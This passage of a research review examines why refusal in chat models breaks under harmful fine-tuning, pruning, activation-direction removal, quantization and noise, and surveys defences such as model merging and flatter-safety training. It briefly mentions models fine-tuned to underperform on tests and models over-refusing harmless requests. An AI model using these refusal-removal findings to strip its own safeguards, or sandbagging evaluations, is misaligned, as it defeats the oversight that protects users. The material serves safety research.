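They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. On news classification, 17.6% of replies were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% with the penalty, while accuracy was 84.3% in both cases. On school mathematics, the penalty reduced unsafe replies from 56.0% to 14.4% and accuracy rose from 23.8% to 26.0%. Evidently, the model can learn the task without the weight change that removes refusal.

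When Yang and colleagues instead penalized the part of the update along the alignment direction, the share of unsafe replies stayed high. They take this as confirmation that the perpendicular part causes the harm. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cosines imply that almost all of a harmful update is perpendicular. The perpendicular penalty therefore probably holds back nearly all movement, and the other penalty almost none. The method may work partly by keeping the weights closer to their starting values.

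### Mixing a fine-tuned model with the original

Studies of model merging, which aim to recover safety after fine-tuning, also follow lines through weight space, usually between an aligned checkpoint and a version fine-tuned for a particular task. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) did this for Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on harmless data for reasoning, medical advice, programming and tool use. It measured task performance and the attack success rate on AdvBench at several points on each line, averaged over three training runs.

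Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every case. Across mixtures of the aligned and fine-tuned weights, task performance and ASR traced a smooth curve, and some mixtures had nearly the original ASR while matching or exceeding the fine-tuned model's task performance. The researchers chose the final mixture by its task performance on validation data, so its low ASR did not come from selecting for it. A model moving from the aligned checkpoint toward the fine-tuned one can therefore gain much of the new skill before it becomes much less likely to refuse.

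The main skill improves on these lines, whereas it fails in noise experiments. Farn and colleagues also tested Llama-3 on IFEval, which measures instruction following, a skill the training did not target. The score fell after fine-tuning on each of the four tasks, most for reasoning and medical advice, and merging restored it to near its original level. So even harmless training can damage an untargeted skill as well as refusal.

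*SafeMERGE* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models fine-tuned on school mathematics. Giving the safety-aligned model a larger share of the merge lowered both harmfulness and the mathematics score. Merging as few as eight layers recovered much of the lost safety.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) varies the strength of a safety correction and shows that refusal fails when the correction is too weak, while task performance fails when it is too strong. The experiment starts from a Llama-2-7B-Chat model fine-tuned on database queries mixed with 100 harmful examples, and adds the correction with strength α. The attack success rate stayed relatively high at low strengths, then dropped sharply once α exceeded 0.8 and settled near zero. Above 1.2, task performance fell rapidly because the model refused too many harmless requests.

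At α = 1, the corrected model refused harmful requests and did its task. Which of these failed first depended only on the direction of the weight change. Reducing α by somewhat more than 0.2 weakened refusal first, while increasing it by a similar amount damaged task performance first. Performance fell because the model refused too often, though, so it may still have had the underlying skill.

### A narrow region or a harmful direction

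A simple model puts numbers on how a wide basin under random noise can coexist with a harmful direction. Suppose that refusal fails once the weights have moved a distance m along one particular direction u. If the model moves in a direction whose cosine with u is c, it travels only c units along u for each unit of distance. The width of refusal in that direction is therefore

R = m / c

In a space of n dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of 1/√n with u, so the width under random noise is m·√n. Harmful training removed Qwen's refusals after a move of 0.071, so m is at most 0.071. Since √n is about 83,700 for Qwen, the width could be as large as about 5,900. The noise experiments on Qwen ended at a length of about 840, and every score had collapsed by then. If m is near its upper limit, general damage from the noise would have broken the model long before the noise moved it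 far enough along u to remove its refusals.

Harmful training teaches the model to stop refusing but doesn't target its mathematical ability, and ten steps leave little time to damage that ability by accident. If the model loses only refusal, that is therefore evidence that the training moved the weights in a harmful direction, not that a small change in any direction would remove refusal.

Training can also lower a skill score on purpose, as when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned some models to do badly on tests. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging directions, but all the curves had already reached their worst value at the smallest step on the plot, so we cannot tell from the search whether refusal or skill fails after a smaller weight change.

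Comparing those distances would be a fairer test of fragility. Researchers could train one copy of a model to comply with harmful requests and another to give wrong answers in mathematics, using the same number of examples and the same training method. They could then measure how far each copy's weights move before it loses the targeted behaviour, and check that the other behaviour survives. If refusal consistently failed after a much shorter move, it would be more fragile even when both behaviours were targeted.

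The insecure-code experiment comes closest to suggesting such an asymmetry. Its data did not directly train the model to answer harmful requests, but it still narrowed the basin for refusal and not the one for general knowledge (MMLU). However, insecure code is a kind of harmful output, so the direction of the weight change was not neutral. A matching experiment would need data that narrows the MMLU basin as an equally indirect side effect and leaves the refusal basin unchanged.

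## Whether refusal is fragile because little of the model carries it

A few steps of harmful training can remove refusal and leave a model's other skills intact. One explanation is that refusal depends on only a few parts of the model, so a small change in the right place is enough to remove it. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in the weights, the activations and the opening words of a reply. Their findings explain the effect of targeted changes fairly well, but they don't imply that noise or rounding will remove refusal before it removes other skills.

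### A small share of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of two Llama-2 chat models for their importance to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to following ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusal but not much for ordinary instructions. Removing them raised the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 AdvBench requests from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six standard tasks stayed above 50%.

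That accuracy threshold is lenient. The original 7-billion-weight model scored 58%, and guessing would average about 37.5%, since three of the tasks have two options and three have four. A copy that scores 50% has lost about 39% of the original's margin over guessing. A second analysis gives a clearer result. It split each weight matrix into 4,096 simple components called ranks, and changing fewer than 100 of them (about 2.5%) severely weakened refusal. One copy had an ASR of 71% with its accuracy still at 58%.

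The 3% figure excludes weights that refusal shares with other abilities. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important to refusal without excluding the shared ones, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Refusal therefore depends on more of the model than the 3% suggests.

If a fixed set of weights carries refusal, researchers should find roughly the same set whichever list of harmful requests they use. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with ten lists. They divided the number of weights or neurons found with all ten lists by the number found with at least one. For the methods that score weights or neurons directly, the ratio was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 when they excluded the parts that also matter for ordinary requests. They conclude that current methods don't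 reliably find a stable safety region.

But a ten-way overlap is a strict measure. If a fixed set did exist and each list contained a random 88% of it, only 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%, of the set would appear in all ten. A ratio as low as 0.14 would result if each list contained 82%. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that the safety weights can be identified exactly than against the idea that refusal is concentrated.

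Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, challenge that idea more directly. They found the most prominent directions in the weight changes that safety training had made in five Llama and Qwen models. They then trained the models further, on mathematics problems or on harmful replies, and kept only the part of each new weight change that lay along those directions. In both cases, that part had more effect than an equally large part along random directions. When they removed the same directions from the weight changes made by training on a mixture of the two, the effects on mathematics and on harmful replies shrank together.

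They also compared the weight changes with one another, and those from harmful training and mathematics training overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the strongest overlap should have been between alignment and harmful training, because they push refusal in opposite directions.

These results show that the main directions of alignment are sensitive in general, not specific to safety. They do not rule out a small safety-specific component like the one Wei and colleagues isolated, because a search that starts from the largest changes could miss it. If refusal and skill depend on the same sensitive directions, noise along those directions should damage both.

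### One direction in the activations

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Removing it made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

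Removing the direction barely affected other skills. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K moved by no more than 1.5 points. Only scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, and some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. This is strong evidence that a targeted change can remove refusal without much loss of other skills.

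Refusal depends on more than this one direction. With their default system prompt, the altered Llama-2 models gave harmful answers to only 4% to 23% of HarmBench requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear, and finds a distinct direction for each. Some refusal components remained after the researchers removed a direction. As summarized in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing. A model can therefore stop refusing while it still represents the request as harmful.

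Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping subspaces, with no distinct region for safety. This is only weak evidence against a single refusal direction, because the overlap measure can easily miss one important direction. If two sets of prompts share 99 of their 100 main directions, the overlap is 99%, even if the remaining direction separates them perfectly.

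Refusal is not the only behaviour that depends on a single direction. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, also found a direction for whether the model treats a statement as true.

Many neurons can also contribute to one direction, and the number seems to vary between models. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) measured the refusal gap, the average score a model gives to refusing first words minus the average it gives to complying ones. In Qwen3-4B, 50 of about 350,000 neurons accounted for 64% of this gap, while 50 random neurons from the same layers accounted for almost none. The same test reduced the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. In Qwen3-4B, comparable sets of neurons for mathematics, programming and factual recall had no effect on those behaviours, which suggests that refusal is unusually concentrated in that model.

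Removing the 50 neurons changed how Qwen3-4B refused more than whether it helped. On 520 AdvBench requests, 80% of the replies changed form, most often from a stock refusal to a warning about illegality and harm. The model complied only three times, each time with a disclaimer. In a smaller test by the same group, 12 of 14 refusals turned into what the group counted as compliance, so the result depends heavily on the requests or the scoring. In this model, a few neurons may carry the stock refusal but not the underlying reluctance to help.

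### The first words of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave pretrained and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B the same harmful answers and compared the probabilities for each next token. Safety training had changed these probabilities most over the first few tokens and much less later on.

Even a pretrained model is mostly safe when its reply opens with a refusal. When replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for pretrained Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making such openings likely. Conversely, if a reply begins with part of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models often continue it.

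This helps explain why training on harmful examples works so fast. In Llama-2-7B-chat, six training steps on 100 such examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most.

Later work suggests that the training method causes this shallowness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply, preference training done in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as it writes more of a harmful reply. So the signal is still present later in the reply, but ordinary safety training does little to make the model act on it.

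### What concentration predicts for noise

Suppose that k of a model's d weights matter for refusal. A random perturbation of norm r puts a norm of only about

r·√(k/d)

into those weights. For 3% of the weights, the square root is 0.17, so they receive 17% of the perturbation's norm. If they are of ordinary size, they also hold 17% of the norm of all the weights. A 9% rounding error therefore changes them by about 9%, the same proportion as any other weights.

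Removing those weights changes them by 100%. The total change is again about 17% of the norm of all the weights, slightly less than the error from 3-bit rounding, but all of it is in the weights to which refusal is most sensitive. Concentration therefore predicts that refusal will be fragile to a targeted change, but not necessarily to noise. Rounding might be a mild exception, because Kadadekar found larger rounding errors in safety-associated neurons, although the difference did not explain which copies lost their refusals.

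*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* turns this reasoning into a theorem. For a short step of length η in a random direction, the expected loss of a behaviour is approximately

η²·Tr(F) / (2n)

where n is the number of weights and Tr(F) is the total curvature, which adds up how sharply the behaviour changes along every direction. Two invented behaviours with the same total show what this implies:

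| Behaviour | Sensitive directions | Curvature of each | Total curvature | Average loss from noise | Loss in the worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500·η²/n | 500·η² |
| Spread out | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 500·η²/n | 0.5·η² |

Noise does the same average damage to both, but the worst direction does 1,000 times as much damage to the concentrated one as to the other. The paper argues that benign fine-tuning cannot move the weights in a random direction, because it weakens refusal far more than the theorem predicts for a random step.

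Concentration should also make the damage from noise less predictable. In this model, the standard deviation between random draws is 141% of the average loss for the concentrated behaviour and about 4.5% for the less concentrated one. This fits Badkur and Dak's experiment, in which refusal varied much more between random seeds than skill did. The match is only suggestive, because they measured a rate rather than a smooth loss.

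Depending on only the first few tokens may help a refusal survive noise. If noise has a 0.1% chance of spoiling any one important token, a refusal that depends on three tokens fails 0.3% of the time, while a program that needs 200 correct tokens fails 18% of the time. This advantage shrinks if noise changes a refusal's opening tokens much more easily than a program's tokens.

### Fewer parts average out less error

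There is a good argument on the other side. Suppose that a behaviour depends on the sum of n equal contributions, and that noise changes each one independently by a relative amount ε. Random errors partly cancel, so the relative error of the sum is

ε / √n

With ε = 9%, the relative error in the total is 1.3% for 50 contributions and 0.13% for 5,000. When few parts of the model carry a behaviour, the noise averages out less, so the behaviour should be more fragile even though the noise does not target it.

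The argument is sound, but how much it matters depends on how small n is. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is still 210 million, which is plenty for errors to cancel. The 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B are a stronger case, but even there the effect could be small. If the neurons contributed equally to 64% of the refusal gap, and rounding changed each one's contribution independently by 9%, the gap would move by only about 0.8%.

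Real errors are not fully independent, because an error in an early layer reaches many later neurons at once. If all 50 contributions shrank together by 9%, the gap would fall by about 6%. That could change the outcome for a request that the model was almost equally likely to refuse or comply with, but not for one that it refuses firmly.

The averaging argument does not contradict the theorem. When fewer parts carry a behaviour, each part matters more, which raises the total curvature. On average, noise damages refusal more than skills only if refusal has the higher total curvature. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) comes closest to measuring this. It reports that alignment leaves the safety geometry flatter than in the baseline, and that benign fine-tuning then concentrates sharpness in the later layers again. The flattening counts against the claim that alignment itself creates a sharp,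 narrow structure, but a comparison with the curvature of mathematics or programming would be more relevant.

### What happens to the refusal direction under compression

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked whether compression disturbs the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They quantized both models with AWQ and with an 8-bit method. They also pruned them, which means setting some of the weights to zero. A cosine of 1 means that the direction has not turned at all:

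| Copy | Cosine with the original direction | ASR, plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 1 | 16% |
| Llama-2, 8 bits | 0.996 | not given |
| Llama-2, AWQ | 0.996 | not given |
| Llama-2, pruned using refusals | 0.351 | 17% |
| Llama-2, pruned using general text | 0.539 | 17% |
| Llama-2, smallest weights pruned | 0.337 | 60% |
| Llama-3, original | 1 | 1% |
| Llama-3, 8 bits | 0.990 | not given |
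| Llama-3, AWQ | 0.994 | not given |
| Llama-3, pruned using refusals | 0.732 | 1% |
| Llama-3, pruned using general text | 0.902 | 4% |

Quantization turned the refusal direction by only 5 to 8 degrees, as expected from the projection argument for an untargeted error. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models stay safer than pruned ones because quantization preserves this direction.

Their own figures don't support that conclusion very well. Two pruned copies of Llama-2 have almost the same cosine, 0.351 and 0.337, but one refuses about as often as the original and the other has an attack success rate of 60%. Part of the refusal direction's apparent rotation may come from measuring it at a different layer or token in some pruned copies. The 60% may also reflect general damage, because pruning changes the weights more than simple 4-bit rounding does. If the weights are Gaussian,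 setting the smallest half to zero gives a relative error of about 27%, three times that of the rounding.

A preserved direction does not guarantee that the model will still refuse, either. Kadadekar found the direction almost unchanged even in copies that refused far less, and Kaya found that movement along it predicted behaviour poorly.

Removing weights at random is a more direct test of untargeted damage. When Wei and colleagues removed just 10% of Llama-2-7B-chat's weights this way, accuracy fell below 50% and safety also declined noticeably. Refusal clearly failed first when they removed the selected 3%, but not when they removed weights at random.

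If concentration made refusal fragile to rounding, the models with the most concentrated refusal should lose the most of it. The refusal gap depended on fewer neurons in Qwen3-4B than in Llama-3.2-3B, but Kaya found no significant change in Qwen3-4B's compliance at 4 bits, while Llama complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than before rounding. These results don't show the expected pattern, though two models are too few to settle the question.

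For targeted changes, the best-supported explanation is that refusal depends on a single direction, since Arditi and colleagues could use that direction to both weaken and induce refusal in all 13 models. The evidence that refusal depends on a small share of safety-specific weights is narrower and comes mainly from Llama-2. Refusal's dependence on the first few tokens helps explain why harmful training and compliant openings are so effective. For random noise and rounding, the concentration of refusal in a small part of the model may explain why results vary between draws, but there is little evidence that it makes refusal fail before capability.

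## Whether refusal is fragile because it is weakly held or trained late

A behaviour can also be easy to disturb because the model gives it only slightly more probability than the alternatives, however many weights contribute to that difference. Safety training's effects may also be easier to undo because it comes after pretraining and uses much less data. Researchers have tested the first explanation mainly by quantizing models and the second mainly by fine-tuning them.

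### A simple model of margins

The margin of a choice is how far the model's preferred option, such as refusing, leads the alternative before the weights change. If a perturbation adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to a margin m, the choice flips when the noise outweighs the lead. The probability of this is

Φ(−m/s)

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

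*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) concerns rounding the intermediate results that a model stores while generating text. It derives noise of this form from errors in the activations. It assumes that the model refuses when the margin m = w·h − θ is positive, where h is the internal state, w is a fixed direction and θ is a threshold. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of h then changes the margin by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation s = σ·‖w‖.

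Suppose, with invented numbers, that a choice has a margin of 6. It flips 0.1% of the time at s = 2 and 6.7% of the time at s = 4. Removing one bit of precision would cause roughly this increase in noise, because, as Ferrara points out, the typical rounding error doubles with each bit removed. The table gives the probability that three behaviours survive:

| Behaviour | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
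| Firm refusal: one choice, m = 6 | 99.9% | 93.3% |
| Long task: 20 choices, each with m = 6 | 97% | 25% |
| Borderline refusal: one choice, m = 1 | 69% | 60% |

With equal margins, the long task fails well before the firm refusal because it has 20 chances to go wrong. The borderline refusal flips 31% of the time at s = 2, when the long task still nearly always succeeds. At s = 4, the long task fails more often than the borderline refusal. Whether the same model seems to lose refusal or skill first therefore depends on the requests and the amount of noise.

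This illustration is simplified. In a real language model, errors in different choices are not independent, and the model can sometimes correct a mistake. Flipping a refusal may not produce a harmful answer, because writing a useful one also takes many correct choices. The illustration also allows only two options per choice, so it cannot represent gibberish, and noise can never flip more than half of the choices.

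### Weakly held choices do flip first

Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, provide good evidence that margins predict which answers change after quantization. They measured the margin as the difference in probability between a model's best and second-best answer options. Answers with small margins were likely to change. Correct answers had larger margins on average than wrong ones, so they changed less often.

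In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) found a similar pattern in Clef-flash, a model that chooses among given options. Questions on which the original model gave its top option a probability below 70% made up 16% of the test but 86% to 100% of the changed answers, depending on the format. One of the 4-bit copies changed only 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original was at least 90% confident.

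These are correlations, and uncertain questions could differ from the others in some other way. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) studied 50 quantized models in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* and found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. They also intervened with preference optimization and report causal evidence that uncertainty drives the changes. However, they tested social bias, not refusal.

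The exact formula is less reliable than the general pattern. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested the formula on reward models, which score replies. The margin in this case is the difference between the scores of two replies. The researchers estimated s from the changes in margin on half of the test pairs and used it to predict flips on the other half. The formula predicted more flips than occurred in all 30 settings.

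It could also predict too few flips for language models that judge two replies by choosing a token, "A" or "B". For 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. This result is more relevant to refusal, since a chat model also starts to refuse or comply by choosing a token. But *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports a close fit for two models that fill in many positions of a text at once. On school mathematics, a fitted Gaussian curve differed from the observed flip rate by less than one percentage point on average, and choices that were nearly tied flipped about half the time.

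Margins may also explain why larger models have wider basins. In one family of reward models, Shewale and colleagues found that the share of decisions with a margin below 2s, small enough for noise to overturn easily, fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% at 8 billion.

### Whether refusals are weakly held

In *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization*, Razan and Shivam (2026) tested refusal using margins at the first token of the reply. According to Kaya's summary, the refusals that broke under 4-bit rounding were those the original model had held most weakly. Rounding also caused more flips than expected from random weight noise.

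Their first result directly supports the margin explanation. The second agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that rounding damaged Llama-3-8B's refusals more than noise did. But Razan and Shivam did not test shuffled or reversed versions of the real error, so their comparison does not show why that error did more damage.

This does not show that refusals are generally weaker than skills. Ferrara argues that refusals of openly harmful requests have wide margins because safety training reinforces them directly. If every such margin is larger than m₀, at most a fraction Φ(−m₀/s) of the refusals flip, and this bound stays close to zero until s is a sizeable fraction of m₀. This would explain why every quantized version of Qwen3.6-27B still refused 98% of openly harmful requests.

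If weak margins determine what breaks, a quantized model's failures should mostly be ones that already occurred occasionally in the original. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports this for agents (models that use software tools). The failures before and after quantization had a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18% were new.

If refusal is fragile because it is weakly held, models that already comply with some harmful requests should lose the most safety. The evidence is mixed. SmolLM3-3B had the weakest refusals in Prasad and Pal's survey and showed the clearest loss of safety. But in experiments by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2-7B refused less reliably than Llama-3-8B, yet only Llama's refusals weakened under 4-bit rounding.

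### Margins that shrink or shift

Rounding may change margins systematically as well as adding noise. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied this in 16 language models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, they modelled the new margin as

m′ = c·m + b

with c usually below 1, and used the fit to predict flip rates. Kaya adds that quantization affected different kinds of decision to different degrees.

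Shrinkage alone flips nothing, because multiplying a positive margin by a positive c leaves it positive. But it makes noise more dangerous. With both effects included, the flip probability becomes

Φ(−(c·m + b)/s)

For m = 6, s = 2 and b = 0, lowering c from 1 to 0.8 raises the flip rate from 0.1% to 0.8%. If c were lower for refusal than for mathematics, refusal could fail first even with equal starting margins.

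The term b moves every margin by the same amount. Without noise, the model switches at an original margin of −b/c instead of 0. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) derives the same boundary for models that accept images, although the shift there comes from irrelevant text in the prompt, not from a change to the weights.

A shift can turn many scattered flips into a net change. Suppose that a model refuses 100 borderline requests with a margin of +1 and complies with another 100 with a margin of −1. With c = 1 and s = 2, the expected results are:

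| Shift b | Refusals that become compliance | Compliance that becomes refusal | Total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 31 | 100 |
| −1 | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| +1 | 16 | 50 | 134 |

The number of changed replies is nearly the same in every row. Without a shift, changes in the two directions cancel out, but with b = −1 the model loses a third of its refusals. The same shift raises the flip rate of firm refusals (m = 6) only from 0.1% to 0.6%.

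Noise without a shift can also cause a net change if the margins are unequal. For example, a model that refuses everything can only lose refusals. But a change caused this way would be the same, on average, for an error and its mirror image. In Kaya's experiments, using the mirror image reversed the estimated change in both models, which suggests a shift.

Kaya estimates that the part of each change that depends on the error's sign is +4.6 points of compliance for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B. In both models, this part is larger than the part that symmetric noise could have caused.

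Abbas and colleagues also tested their models on the 250 safe requests from XSTest, and the results fit the same explanation. After 4-bit quantization, the refusal rate on these requests rose by 22.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Neither model's refusal rate on openly harmful requests changed significantly. A shift should have this effect if the safe requests are borderline and refusals of harmful ones are firmly held.

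A single weight error could plausibly shift many refusals together. A small error E changes the margin of request i by about gᵢ·E, where gᵢ is that margin's sensitivity to each weight. If refusals depend on a shared direction, their sensitivities should be similar, so one error shifts most of their margins the same way. Mathematics problems have different answers, so their sensitivities probably have less in common and more of the changes cancel out across problems.

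On this account, each random error has its own b, which can be positive or negative and averages near zero over many errors. The refusal rate still varies widely from one error to the next, as Badkur and Dak found in their noise experiment. This remains a hypothesis, but measuring each request's refusal margin before and after rounding would test it.

### A test of shrinkage in a smaller model

Khan and Tiwari fitted the same line to Laya, a model with 421 million weights that reads a text and a question and chooses one of several named options. They defined the margin as the lead of the original model's preferred option over the best alternative, measured in log-probability. They fitted the line on half of 1,494 synthetic items and predicted the flips in the other half. When they rounded the weights in groups of 32, the results were:

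| Bits | Slope c | Offset b | Remaining noise s | Predicted flips | Observed flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 13.7% | 15.3% |

The slope stayed close to 1, so the margins fell by a roughly constant amount regardless of their size, and the noise grew. Wu and colleagues found that margins in language models shrank in proportion to their size. The results may differ because Laya is a different kind of model. Rounding therefore does not always cause proportional shrinkage.

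The negative offset means that the preferred option's lead shrank on average, whichever option that was, so it is also not the kind of shift that would make a chat model more compliant. Noise alone could cause part of this when a question has many options, because the highest score among several noisy rivals tends to exceed the best rival's original score. To detect a lean towards compliance, researchers would have to measure every margin as refusal minus compliance, including for requests that the model originally answered.

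### Elasticity and the amount of training data

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of why safety training is easy to undo. They use "elasticity" to mean a model's tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining when it is trained further. Their theory treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits.

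The theorem considers a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a smaller one D₂ (alignment) and a much smaller new one D₃. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both older datasets less well, but the damage is inversely proportional to their size:

(loss on D₂) / (loss on D₁) ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|

up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, alignment would deteriorate about 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

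In the first of two tests of this idea, they fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three stages. They then trained later versions on the replies of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the replies of later ones. The later versions had lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which they interpret as a sign that returning to an earlier stage is easier than advancing to a later one.

That interpretation is uncertain because the two directions use different replies, and the earlier model's replies may simply be easier to predict. The effect was also not specific to safety, since in both Llama 2 models the relative gap was larger for the general instruction data (Alpaca) than for the safety data.

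The second experiment is more informative. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. Their safer start could explain why they declined faster, but not why they ended up less safe.

They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. So elasticity, if it is real, seems to apply to fine-tuned behaviours in general. This fits Tice and colleagues' finding that weight noise can weaken a trained tendency to underperform on tests.

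The rebound was also faster in larger models. The initial decline during training on negative examples grew steeper with size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. Larger models have wider safety basins under random noise, however. A larger model can therefore be more robust to noise yet easier to retrain, which makes elasticity a poor explanation for the effects of noise or rounding.

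### Why lateness does not single out safety

The theorem concerns how much data each behaviour received. It leaves out the order of training because it treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation. The perturbation it covers is further training, which adjusts the weights to fit new text, whereas noise and rounding change them without any training objective.

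Lateness alone would not explain a difference between refusal and skill, because developers also refine mathematics and programming after pretraining. In the Gemma model that Hu and colleagues tested, most of the score on hard mathematics problems came from this later training. If late behaviours always failed first, programming and refusal should both have narrower basins than general knowledge. Chen and colleagues found this for programming in Llama and Qwen, but not for refusal.

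Random noise probably does not erase a small change made late in training, even when the noise is much larger than the change. One pass over Alpaca moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights by a distance of 3.14. Random noise of length 251 typically moves them only 0.003 along the direction of that change, so it leaves the change almost intact.

Rounding preserves small trained changes on average if the weights are spread evenly between levels, even though the step between levels is much larger than the changes. A distance of 3.14 spread over 7 billion weights changes each one by about 0.00004. If the weights have a typical size of 0.02, the step in simple 4-bit rounding is about 0.006. Training would then make only about 0.5% of the weights round to a different level, but each of those would move by a full step, more than 150 times the typical trained change, which offsets the weights that don't move.

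Noise and rounding can still damage a behaviour trained late through the errors they add elsewhere. But they do not specifically undo the most recent training in the way that moving the weights back towards their pretrained values does.

### Training for a flatter safety region

If safety training leaves refusal in a narrow region of weight space, widening that region should make refusal more robust. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, developed a training method, ShaPO, that tries to do this without constraining the rest of the model. It minimizes the worst loss within a distance ρ:

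max L(θ + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where L is the safety training loss and ε may change only the weights most closely linked to safety.

They chose those weights by training a linear classifier to separate safe from unsafe replies by the model's internal state, then selecting the 1% of neurons whose output was most closely aligned with the classifier's direction. During training, the method periodically moves the selected weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes an update there, and applies it to the original weights. Liu and colleagues pursued a similar goal using zeroth-order steps with random directions.

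The most useful experiment changes only which weights the method perturbs. Yang, Tao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a standard preference objective and measured the attack success rate on four sets of requests that differed from the training data. The averages under two judge models were:

| Weights perturbed in training | ASR, MD-Judge | ASR, Nemotron Safety Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 16.9% |
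| A random selection | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| The safety-related 1% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Perturbing the selected weights lowered the rate by 2 to 3 points, while perturbing the same number of randomly chosen weights barely changed it. This is causal evidence that the geometry around the selected weights affects safety, but the effect is small. On requests like those in the training data, perturbing the selected weights gave no consistent benefit.

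The full method reached a much lower average of 1.4%, but most of that improvement came from a different preference objective. Without any perturbation of the weights, that objective reached 2.1%, compared with 22.9% for the standard one.

The experiment is only an indirect test of fragility to weight changes, because Yang, Tao and colleagues did not add noise to the finished models or quantize them. They did measure the largest curvature of the loss, which was 15.0 after standard preference training and 6.2 after ShaPO. They also derived a safe distance proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is this curvature. By that formula, the drop in curvature would increase the safe distance by about 55% if nothing else changed.

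They report no tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge, so the effect on skill is unknown. A wider safety region would be less useful if the model also lost skill. A model can also lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

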